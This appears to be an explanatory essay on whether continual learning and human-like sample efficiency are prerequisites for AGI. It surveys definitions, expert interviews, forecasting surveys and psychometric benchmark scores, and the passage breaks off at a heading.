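# Which problems must be solved before artificial general intelligence? Continual learning, sample efficiency and the choice of milestones

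## What does it mean to say that AGI requires a capability?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, though researchers' definitions differ and they have no agreed test for it. Forecasters often start from a list of abilities that current systems lack. The two most often listed are continual learning, roughly the ability to keep learning while in use, and human-like sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little practice. The usual claim is that AGI cannot arrive until someone has solved both, but the strength of that claim depends on what "cannot" means.

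An office assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, might do good work on its first day tidying transcripts, drafting posts and fixing small bugs, but be no better at it six months later. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, popularized a version of this case in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, after spending perhaps a hundred hours building such tools for his own production work. He scored the models five out of ten on simple language tasks and called that impressive, but complained that they didn't improve, while his human editors got better by noticing small things for themselves. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives a similar example of a coding assistant that repeats a mistake after a hundred corrections.

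The cause is how developers train these systems. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network influences another. Developers adjust the weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards when a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests. After release the weights normally stay frozen, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so praise or blame in a chat doesn't change them.

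The assistant does adapt within a conversation. Patel describes writing an essay with a model whose early suggestions were all bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. This is in-context learning, in which the model adjusts to information in its current input without any change to its weights. The adaptation is limited to the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and it does not last. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no new ones. Some products save notes from earlier chats in a database for the model to look up later, but this doesn't change the weights either.

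The assistant lacks continual learning, which means learning lasting new skills and facts from experience while in use, without losing old ones. Keeping the old ones is the hard part. When a network trains on something new, the weights that held the old knowledge also change, and earlier abilities can collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a common measure of it. For each earlier task, the model's present score is subtracted from the best score it ever reached, and the differences are averaged. A model that once scored 80 on contract summaries and scores 50 after training on mathematics has forgotten 30 points on that task. Training on old and new data together is the obvious remedy, but Guo and colleagues consider it often impractical because of storage costs and privacy. A developer can also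 update the weights in separate large runs and replace the old version with the new one each time, which is called periodic retraining.

Sample efficiency, as distinct from continual learning, is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. One system might update its weights every night but need ten thousand corrections to learn what a new employee learns from one, while another might learn from a single correction but forget it by the next day. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's essay, thinks that current models learn less than people do from each update and are less reliable at telling whether they have done something well. He regards both as differences of degree.

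Writers also disagree about how much "continual learning" covers. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues include in-context learning and memory features along with changes to the weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Oxford Martin AIGI ties the term to changed weights. It seems safer to judge by whether the assistant is better in month six and stays better, whatever changed inside it.

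### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says "AGI requires continual learning" may mean any of the following.

1. AGI requires it by definition. A system without it does not count as AGI, whatever else the system can do.
2. No possible AGI could lack it. However anyone built the system, it could not match people across nearly all cognitive work without this ability.
3. The first AGI will need it, given that developers build that system by extending present methods.
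4. AI will not transform the economy without it.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. The definitional claim is a choice about words, so no experiment can refute it, though the choice may turn out to be unhelpful. The claim about every possible AGI is the hardest to establish, because it covers designs that nobody has thought of, and a single counterexample would refute it. Its best support is probably that real jobs involve many facts nobody could have put into the training data, such as a client's taste or what a team decided last Tuesday. Any system that does those jobs must pick up such facts as it works, but this doesn't settle whether its weights must change.

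The claim about the first AGI is a narrower prediction about what engineers can do with present methods and budgets. It can be true even if some unusual design could work without continual learning, as long as nobody builds that design first. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that some experts expect continued scaling of LLMs to be enough for AGI, while others think the field needs a fundamental change of approach. Its interviews were mostly with the first group, so they cannot show which group is right.

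The economic claim is largely independent of the other three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human review, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it measurably affects society. AGI could exist inside one company for some time before the economy changed much, and AI that falls short of AGI could change the economy a great deal.

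Patel makes a fairly strong version of the economic claim. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, because models that cannot build up context cannot work as real employees. He was answering Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who thought that even if progress stalled, developers could collect enough data on each white-collar task to automate such work within five years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer quotes, also expects LLMs to have a transformational impact even if they never gain continual learning. Neither prediction settles whether AGI requires continual learning, since one can accept both and still hold that it does.

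A definition of AGI can also require a capability that AI research may not need. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes continual learning in its definition. It also describes "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and says that some strategically important kinds of AI can arrive before or after AGI. So a system might fall short of AGI because it lacks long-term memory, yet still be able to design its successors, if that research turned out not to need such memory. Accepting this definition therefore implies very little about what AI can do before AGI arrives.

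### Requirements and their lookalikes

A required capability is one without which a system could not be AGI, either by definition or in practice. A sufficient capability is one that would guarantee AGI. Continual learning alone is not sufficient, because the algorithms that choose posts for social media users already learn continuously to some extent, and nobody considers them AGI.

Continual learning might be sufficient for AGI when combined with what models can already do, which is closer to what enthusiasts have in mind. Patel suggests that an AI able to learn on the job could combine what all its copies learn, and so might become a superintelligence quite rapidly with no further advance in algorithms. Greenblatt cautions that this might be slower if efficient learning takes a lot of computing power. People who call continual learning "the missing piece" are claiming both that AGI needs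 it and that nothing else is missing, and evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second.

Other abilities are helpful but not required, and frameworks can differ on which ones these are. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. But they leave speed out of their ten cognitive faculties, partly because it also depends on hardware and networks. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed as one of their ten components, which makes it a requirement in their scheme.

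Abilities that arrive at the same time as AGI are easy to mistake for requirements. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Transformer, expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied to Patel that AI systems that automate AI research would soon lead to flexible online learning. If either is right, the first AGI may well learn continually, but today's lack of continual learning would not be delaying AGI. A milestone is any task or ability whose achievement people take as a sign of progress towards AGI, whether or not AGI requires it.

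### How a definition fixes the list

The definition of AGI settles much of the argument over what AGI requires, because it either includes learning as a requirement or leaves it out.

OpenAI's charter, which the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues roughly follows, defines AGI as systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. This definition doesn't include learning, so anyone who claims that AGI requires learning has to show that the work can't be done without it. How much work counts as "most" matters, since jobs that depend on months of accumulated context might fall outside it. A stricter standard in the same report, "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", requires matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, so it requires learning by definition.

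Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten equally weighted components taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. One is long-term memory storage, which they describe as the capability to continually learn new information. Both of the models they tested scored zero on it. They call the use of huge context windows in place of such memory a "capability contortion", meaning a workaround that hides the weakness. Full marks therefore require continual learning. However, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify whether performance under prompting is enough.

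How far a system that cannot learn falls short of AGI depends on how its component scores are combined. Suppose a system has full marks on nine components and zero on the tenth, memory storage. A plain average gives it 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that such a system would suffer from a form of amnesia. Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses the generalized mean, which raises each component score to a power *p*, averages the results, and then takes the *p*-th root. At *p* = 1 this is the plain average. The same system gets 81% at *p* = 1/2 and about 35% at *p* = 1/10, and its score approaches zero as *p* does.

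Burnell and colleagues also work from a cognitive profile. Learning is one of their ten faculties, and they say AI systems should be able to learn and retain new knowledge and skills over time. But they judge what a system accomplishes, not how it does so, and they think some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for artificial systems. An assistant that kept excellent files might therefore meet their standard for memory.

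A third family of definitions treats intelligence as the speed of acquiring skills. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) traces this idea to a 2019 paper in which François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The benchmark paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures this efficiency by counting the actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen. To beat the benchmark, a system must match or exceed human action efficiency, averaged over a private set of such environments. This criterion is almost entirely about sample efficiency and hardly involves retention, since a system with superb in-context learning could pass without remembering anything from one environment to the next.

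| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Is continual learning on the list? | Is human-level sample efficiency on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Only if the work turns out to need it | Only if the work turns out to need it |
| Cognitive profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes, as long-term memory storage | In part, through tests such as inferring a rule from brief feedback |
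| Speed of acquiring skills (*ARC-AGI-3*) | No, beyond what solving one environment takes | Yes, measured in actions |

### Why forecasters care

If AGI requires capabilities that nobody has yet achieved, it cannot arrive before the last of them. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person, for any white-collar work, while Kokotajlo gave even odds for such learning by the end of 2028. If AGI requires this ability, AGI by a given year can be no more likely than the ability by that year. Patel should then give AGI at most even odds by 2032, and Kokotajlo at most even odds by the end of 2028.

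The essay *Continual Learning* goes further, arguing that forecasters can extend a curve for language or reasoning but not for continual learning, which shows no measurable progress. If AGI depends on continual learning, the essay concludes, any confident date for AGI is an illusion. This is a serious worry for forecasts based on trend lines, but the premise that there has been no measurable progress rests on the score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave for memory storage. Forecasters who count memory features and better use of context as partial progress have at least some progress to measure.

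Patel drew a similar conclusion in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Developers were then paying for special training environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this effort is pointless, and if they will not, "AGI is not imminent". The second conclusion follows only if the first AGI needs to learn on the job. Someone who thinks that enough skills trained in advance could add up to AGI will reject it, and that view is consistent with the definition by economic work.

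The four claims therefore imply different delays. If AGI requires continual learning only by definition, the unsolved problem delays when people can call a system AGI, but it may not delay anything a government or an employer cares about. If the claim about every possible AGI or the claim about the first one is true, the system itself cannot arrive until the problem is solved. If the economic claim is true, large-scale change must wait for a solution, whatever laboratories have built by then.

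Any such limit also needs a stated level of skill. In the same December essay, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that within a year laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. A forecaster who lists continual learning as a requirement without saying how much of it AGI needs could therefore be off by most of a decade.

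## How have researchers tried to list what is missing?

Researchers have listed what AI lacks by interviewing experts, mapping which abilities depend on others, asking for predictions of when AI will be able to do particular tasks, and giving AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Whether continual learning and sample efficiency appear on a list depends a good deal on the method used.

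### Asking experts what deep learning lacks

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts about what kept deep learning from reaching high-level machine intelligence. Deep learning is the technique of training many-layered neural networks, and today's language models rely on it. Cremer defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive tests that matter for economic work. Among other things, she asked the experts what deep learning would never be able to do.

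Cremer's interviewees included nine people who worked in machine learning, five computer scientists who specialized in AI, and philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and one expert on animal cognition, according to Cremer and Whittlestone's *Canaries in Technology Mines*. Cremer chose them for the variety of their views, so the interviews can't show how common any opinion was in the field. The interviews took place before OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, which means nobody she spoke to had used a modern chatbot.

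The experts named 40 limitations. Cremer kept each person's own wording, so several items probably describe the same problem. She and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, later rewrote the limitations as a table of 34 abilities that deep learning had yet to achieve. The table includes continual learning and "efficient learning", which means learning from small amounts of data. Two other entries, learning from a constantly changing stream of data and reinterpreting old data without retraining from scratch, are hard to distinguish from continual learning. Another, "scalability", means learning to handle new features without needing disproportionately more data or computing power, which overlaps with sample efficiency. Five or six of the 34 entries concern continual learning or sample efficiency, depending on how one counts.

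Some of the other entries already look dated. The scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, are a rough check on several of them, although stronger models have come out since.

- *Grammar* and *reading comprehension*. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing. Hardly anyone would list either as a barrier today.
- *Mathematical reasoning*. GPT-5 got full marks here too. The test stops at calculus, and the best models of 2026 work well beyond that.
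- *Visual question answering*. GPT-5 got 4 points out of 10 for visual processing, which also includes generating images and reasoning about space. This was a partial success in 2025 and has probably improved.
- *Uncertainty estimation*. There is no direct score for this, but a related weakness is the confident invention of facts, known as hallucination. The breakdown in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* gives GPT-5 zero for avoiding it.
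- *Continual learning*. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the nearest equivalent.
- *Efficient learning*. This is hard to place at all. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues wrote that benchmarks for learning still had large gaps.
- *Conscious perception*, or experiencing the world from a first-person perspective. Nobody has an agreed test for it. It's also unclear why it belongs on the list, since Cremer's definition of high-level machine intelligence concerns only performance.

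"Interpretability" is another odd entry. It means that people can understand what goes on inside a network, which would help researchers but isn't something the system itself does. The table mixes abilities that AI has since gained, abilities that it still lacks, and items that were probably never requirements. A reader in 2020 could not have told from the interviews which was which.

Cremer also looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both raised in support of opposite conclusions. She found five:

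1. whether neural networks form abstract concepts;
2. whether their success on data they have not seen before is a reason for optimism;
3. whether they can, or need to, build causal models that explain their surroundings;
4. whether the ability to plan will emerge from training in sufficiently complex environments;
5. whether they must learn by intervening in the real world.

The five include neither continual learning nor sample efficiency, although experts named both as limitations. Pessimists complained about how much data deep learning needs, but in 2020 both limitations were among many complaints and were not yet the main points of dispute.

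Pessimists generally took the missing abilities as a sign that researchers still lacked some basic insight. Some optimists replied that deep learning would acquire the abilities with more data and computing power, and others replied that intelligence didn't need them. Only the second group disagreed about what AGI requires, since an optimist in the first can accept every item on the list as a requirement and still expect AGI soon.

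### Mapping which abilities depend on which

A list of 40 limitations doesn't show which ones to watch. In *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter first published as a journal article in 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose a way to choose. They want early warning signs of major changes in AI, and they name these signs after the canaries that miners once used to detect bad air.

The method starts with an event that people want warning of, such as high-level machine intelligence or something narrower, like AI that makes it cheap to manipulate voters. The organizers then collect milestones from a varied group of experts. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine learning researchers for milestones on the way to human-level AI, because those researchers have no special knowledge of how to get there. It is better to ask them about the limits of the methods they use every day, and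 to ask psychologists which human capacities they think machines lack. Each limit can then become a milestone.

Next, the experts draw a map in which each milestone is a point and an arrow from A to B means, at a minimum, that progress on A will allow further progress on B. The group can also agree on a stricter reading, in which B is impossible without A. Experts may each draw their own map and then merge them in a chaired discussion, or draw one together and vote where they can't agree.

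Finally, they look for the most important milestones, which can serve as canaries. These either have many outgoing arrows, since progress there should speed up many other things, or are bottlenecks, meaning the only milestone between the present and some important later one. The experts decide how many arrows count as "many".

In Cremer and Whittlestone's hypothetical voter example, the organizers would interview people who run online political campaigns and might hear that voters leave a conversation once they notice they are talking to a bot. The bottleneck would then be the bot's poor command of language. Linguists and machine learning researchers would map out what could improve it, and they might find that many of the arrows start from one skill, such as detecting the sentiment of a message. No group of experts has worked through this example.

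They used the milestones from Cremer's interviews to draw a map for high-level machine intelligence. One chain on the map runs from handling abstract concepts, to accounting for things that nobody can observe directly, to reasoning about causes. They identified three abilities as candidate canaries: forming abstract, symbol-like representations; positing unobservable things; and flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new settings.

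Flexible memory is the one that matters most here. Cremer and Whittlestone explain its arrows one at a time in the earlier, 2020 version of the work. The arrow into it comes from abstract representation, because a system has to compress what it perceives before it can store it efficiently. The arrows out of it lead to:

- continual learning and learning from changing data, since a system must store, retrieve and modify old data as new data comes in;
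- reinterpreting data in the light of new information, which also means retrieving what the system stored before and changing it;
- coping with environments in which rewards come long after the actions that earned them, since the system has to remember those actions;
- reasoning by analogy, which involves comparing a new case with earlier ones.

On this map, better memory would make continual learning possible. Continual learning isn't a gateway to other abilities, and Cremer and Whittlestone did not pick it as a canary. A forecaster who trusted the map and wanted advance notice of continual learning would watch for progress in memory. In the more recent picture, by contrast, continual learning is itself the missing piece.

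Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that they drew the map by themselves, without the group of experts that the method calls for, and that it is "far from definitive". In the 2020 version they also mention an earlier survey in which experts found many different links between AI milestones plausible. The 2020 map gave two canaries and the 2021 map gave three, although both were based on the same interviews. Fuzzy cognitive mapping, the technique they used in 2020, allows each arrow to have a weight that reflects the strength of the link, but they left the weights out, so counting the arrows treats strong and weak links as equal.

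Later events partly test the map. Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that symbol-like representations underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory. Language models have since become very good at the first two, but GPT-5 still scored zero on storing long-term memories. Perhaps the models have such representations but memory needs something more, or perhaps they learned grammar without them. The map is compatible with either explanation, because an arrow on it means only that progress on one ability makes progress on the next more likely. To show what AGI requires, a map would need the stricter kind of arrow, which experts would find much harder to agree on.

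Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low bar for calling something a canary. They wrote for governments and the public, and they think it better to watch a few signs that turn out to mean nothing than to miss one that matters. This seems reasonable for a warning system, but it means the list will contain false alarms by design, which is another reason not to read the canaries as requirements.

### Asking for dates on particular tasks

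Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts project, and her colleagues have instead repeatedly surveyed machine learning researchers about when AI will reach various goals. For their 2016 survey, they wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

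Answers to such broad questions depend heavily on the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that the 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of this 69-year gap may reflect the time needed to put a technology to use. But they also note that different ways of asking about the same goal can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

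Narrower tasks have the advantage that people can later check the answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the dates that machine learning researchers gave in 2016 with those they gave in 2019. For each task, the researchers estimated when the chance of success would reach 25%, 50% and 75%. These are some of the 50% dates:

| Task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Provide phone banking services | 2022 | late 2025 |
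| Fold laundry | early 2024 | early 2026 |
| Translate at human level | 2024 | mid-2025 |
| Write a history essay | 2025 | late 2026 |
| Transcribe human speech | mid-2026 | late 2024 |

For most of these tasks, the predicted date was at least a year later in the second survey than in the first, which suggests that the researchers had become less optimistic. The later forecast for essays was less accurate, because chatbots could write passable history essays by 2023, well before either date.

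A task that sets no limit on training doesn't test sample efficiency, because a developer can succeed by giving the system enough practice. Two of the AI Impacts tasks do limit training. One is to play Atari games well after only 20 minutes of play. The other is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as a human champion has played.

The limit makes a large difference in the Go task. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016, but it had trained on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. A professional who played five games a day for 40 years would finish about 73,000. AlphaGo therefore met the milestone for skill at Go but not the one for learning Go efficiently. Neither of the two limited tasks involves continual learning, since a system could pass both without retaining anything it learned.

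Metaculus, a website where people post and score forecasts, has a well-known question about "weakly general AI" that takes the same approach. Its criteria include learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. This is hard because a player must get past several obstacles before scoring any points, so pressing buttons at random teaches very little.

The question resolves only when a single system meets all of the criteria, so an old video game could delay the date even if AI had already met the rest. That makes the question a poor guide to when AI will match people in general. Sarma and colleagues say its forecast date has moved much closer, but forecasters who quote that date are partly quoting a view about sample efficiency. The video game criterion does include a limit on practice, which most people who list sample efficiency as a requirement for AGI do not give.

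### Testing AI as psychologists test people

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have. They give large groups of people many tests and use a statistical method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one puzzle also tend to do well on certain others, a single ability may lie behind them all. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines the results of this work, and Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten components from it. These are the scores, out of 10 for each component.

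| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years. Most of the increase came from mathematics, reasoning, and handling sound and images, and none came from long-term memory.

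The tests for memory storage closely match the office assistant's failures. One measures whether a system can learn a correction or preference in a particular setting and keep applying it there over time without being prompted. Others cover learning a named sequence of steps, recalling the gist of a story or film, remembering where and when something happened, and repeating a short sequence exactly after a delay. These tests fall into three groups, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* reports that both models scored zero in all three. GPT-5 nevertheless got full marks for working memory with text, which means holding written information in mind and updating it.

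GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage accounts for 10 of the 43 points it fell short of 100, a smaller share than the debate about continual learning might suggest. With perfect storage and no other change, it would have scored 67. The other 33 points were spread over speed, retrieval, working memory, vision, hearing, reasoning and knowledge. Under this definition, therefore, continual learning was not the only thing missing in 2025.

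That calculation depends on giving every domain the same weight. Reynolds (2025) objects to this in *From Checklists to Clusters*, because he doubts that a system that cannot retain anything from one session to the next is generally intelligent at all. On his view, as under the generalized mean in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, the zero can lower the score by far more than 10 points. Reynolds also points out that systems take the tests only once. This seems a particular weakness when testing continual learning, which should make a system better after six months than on the first day.

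This scheme has no separate domain for sample efficiency, and its test of inferring a rule from feedback is only one part of on-the-spot reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and does not directly predict automation.

The definition's website still gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now well behind the leading models. The zero is therefore best read as a finding about 2025 rather than about the state of AI today.

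Burnell and colleagues wrote their framework partly because they thought earlier efforts covered too little of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Eight of their ten faculties are basic building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Continual learning falls under both learning (acquiring knowledge or skills through experience, study or instruction) and memory (keeping and retrieving information over time). Neither definition limits how much experience a system may use, so sample efficiency is again much less prominent.

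They propose to test a system in three stages. Researchers first give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally unpublished ones. Unpublished tasks are especially important for testing learning, because a system that saw the material in training would only be showing what it already knew. Researchers then give the tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each one, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match nearly anyone in the sample.

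Burnell and colleagues' profile is stricter than a total score because a strength in one faculty cannot hide a weakness in another. They expect that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will probably be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. This nearly makes all ten faculties requirements, but they call it a hypothesis, and the three profiles in their paper describe imaginary systems. To test it, someone would have to find an AI that is strong in nine faculties and weak in one, such as learning, and see which tasks it fails.

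They would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may not be separable. This choice could change the verdict on continual learning, since it is another reason an assistant with good files could do well on memory. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

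Google announced a hackathon alongside the framework to build the missing tests, including tests of learning. Until the learning tests exist, nobody can use this framework or any similar one to say very precisely how far AI is from human-level learning.

### How much the lists agree

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a very different kind of list, drawn from interviews. Interviewers asked AI researchers which milestones or evidence would considerably change their minds about AI taking over AI research. The subject came up in 22 of the transcripts. Coding ability was the most common answer, with eight mentions, and one participant suggested 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Several pointed to the growing length of tasks that AI can complete. Working demonstrations of independent research, even unreliable ones, received five mentions.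 Large gains in productivity, such as making human researchers ten times as effective, received three.

Continual learning and sample efficiency are not among these leading answers, probably because the interviewers asked for evidence and people named things they could see a system do. Cremer had asked about the limits of a technique, so she got a list of abilities. Someone could believe that AI must learn continually before it can do independent research and still name the research as the sign to watch for.

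The lists of abilities overlap. Continual learning, or something very close to it, appears in Cremer's interviews and in both frameworks based on human psychology. Sample efficiency appears less consistently. Experts named it in Cremer's interviews, and the Atari, Go and Montezuma's Revenge milestones test it directly, but neither psychological framework lists it separately.

This agreement counts for less because the lists are not independent of one another. Cremer and Whittlestone built their map from Cremer's own interviews. Hendrycks and colleagues started from people because they regard them as "the only existing example of general intelligence", and Burnell and colleagues also started from research on human cognition. People learn all the time and remember much of it for years, so any careful comparison of machines with people will include learning and memory. The overlap is good evidence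 that AI systems differed from people in this respect when the researchers made their lists, but much weaker evidence that an AI would have to close the gap before it could match people at nearly all cognitive work.

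## Why is it hard to tell which capabilities are required?

To prove that AGI requires an ability, someone would have to rule out every way of building AGI without it, and nobody can do that directly. Researchers have instead picked tasks that seemed impossible without the ability and waited to see whether machines could do them. More than once, a machine has done such a task without the ability.

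### Tasks that fell to unexpected methods

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and would not be just a chess program. He thought it might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through vast numbers of possible moves. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, an essay from the time of an earlier match that Kasparov won, Ernest Davis writes that the machine could only produce a very good next move. It couldn't explain what checkmate was, or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

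Davis still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because a reasoner who can step outside the game and think about it has far wider abilities than one who can't. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* reports Hofstadter's own later view that we can learn nothing from Deep Blue's success about how people play chess. Both points may be correct, but making them means conceding that world-class chess doesn't require general intelligence.

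The Winograd schemas were a more careful attempt to find a task that needs common sense. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and that difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. With "small" in place of "big", "it" is the suitcase. A test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing scores 50%.

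Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, tried hard to exclude shortcuts from their test. They rejected a pair of sentences in which women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could tell what "they" referred to while ignoring the rest of the sentence. They argued that access to a large collection of English text probably wouldn't help much, and that a system would have to figure out what was going on to do better than guessing.

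The test stayed difficult for AI systems for less than a decade. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than guessing on the original set scored 57.1% in 2018. A year later RoBERTa, a language model trained on a large collection of text and then trained further for the task, scored 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including two of the test's designers, looked into what had gone wrong. They report that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set could be solved from simple word patterns. In one, a tree falls through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. But these sentences can't account for most of the score, because a system that solved all 37 would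 still have to solve about 89% of the others to reach 90.1%.

Kocijan and colleagues also discuss lenient scoring as an explanation for the high scores, along with training text that gave away some of the knowledge and reasoning the test was meant to probe. When researchers corrected for such problems, existing models scored significantly lower. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to treat common sense as a prerequisite for working out what pronouns refer to. A machine can do this another way, even if people use common sense for it.

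The evidence that language models lacked common sense comes from models several generations old, and current models show a good deal more of it. The Winograd Schema Challenge is still a poor test of common sense, because RoBERTa passed it in 2019 and nobody thought RoBERTa had the common sense of an adult. In February 2011, Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

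In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) suggests why such surprises are common. People are unsure how much thinking a task takes and how easily a machine can do it by a shortcut, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. On his account, Deep Blue's victory taught researchers more about chess than about AI.

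### Abilities that came with scale

Researchers can also be right that AGI needs an ability but wrong that the ability needs its own solution. Language research used to be divided into many separate problems, and a student could spend a whole PhD on one. Even in 2023, the survey form in *It Takes Two to Tango* asked researchers to rate progress on eight of these problems, including translation, summarization, question answering and dependency parsing (working out the grammatical links between words).

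GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor. Christopher Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that he tried GPT-3 on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought that with it he could reproduce in a month what had taken one student five years. Another researcher recalled that many people's research problems disappeared in a day when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

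Nobody had solved these problems one at a time. Sam Bowman, who used to check submissions to a public leaderboard of language tests, noticed that more and more of the results came from applying old or simple ideas at a larger scale. People usually assumed then that models wouldn't get much better than BERT, Google's 2018 model, without new breakthroughs.

Davis made a similar prediction in his review of Hofstadter's book. He compared two works by the computer scientist Eugene Charniak: his 1974 doctoral thesis on how knowledge and inference help readers understand stories, and a 1993 book on extracting statistical patterns from large amounts of text. Davis called Charniak's book very valuable but "intellectually quite conservative", and expected the thesis to be more influential in the long run. Today's language models are much closer to the book's statistical approach.

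The length of a list of missing abilities is therefore a poor guide to how many discoveries AGI requires, though this doesn't mean that AGI could do without reading or grammar. Twelve missing abilities might need twelve new ideas, one new idea, or just a bigger training run. AGI could require continual learning without anyone having to solve it separately.

This lesson has limits. *Has It All Been Solved?* (2023) argues that many research areas remained that large language models did not cover. A problem can also stop being worth a PhD project before anyone has completely solved it, so researchers' memories of abandoned projects probably overstate how much scale achieved. Scale alone also barely improved scores on some tests, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed below.

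### One example of general intelligence

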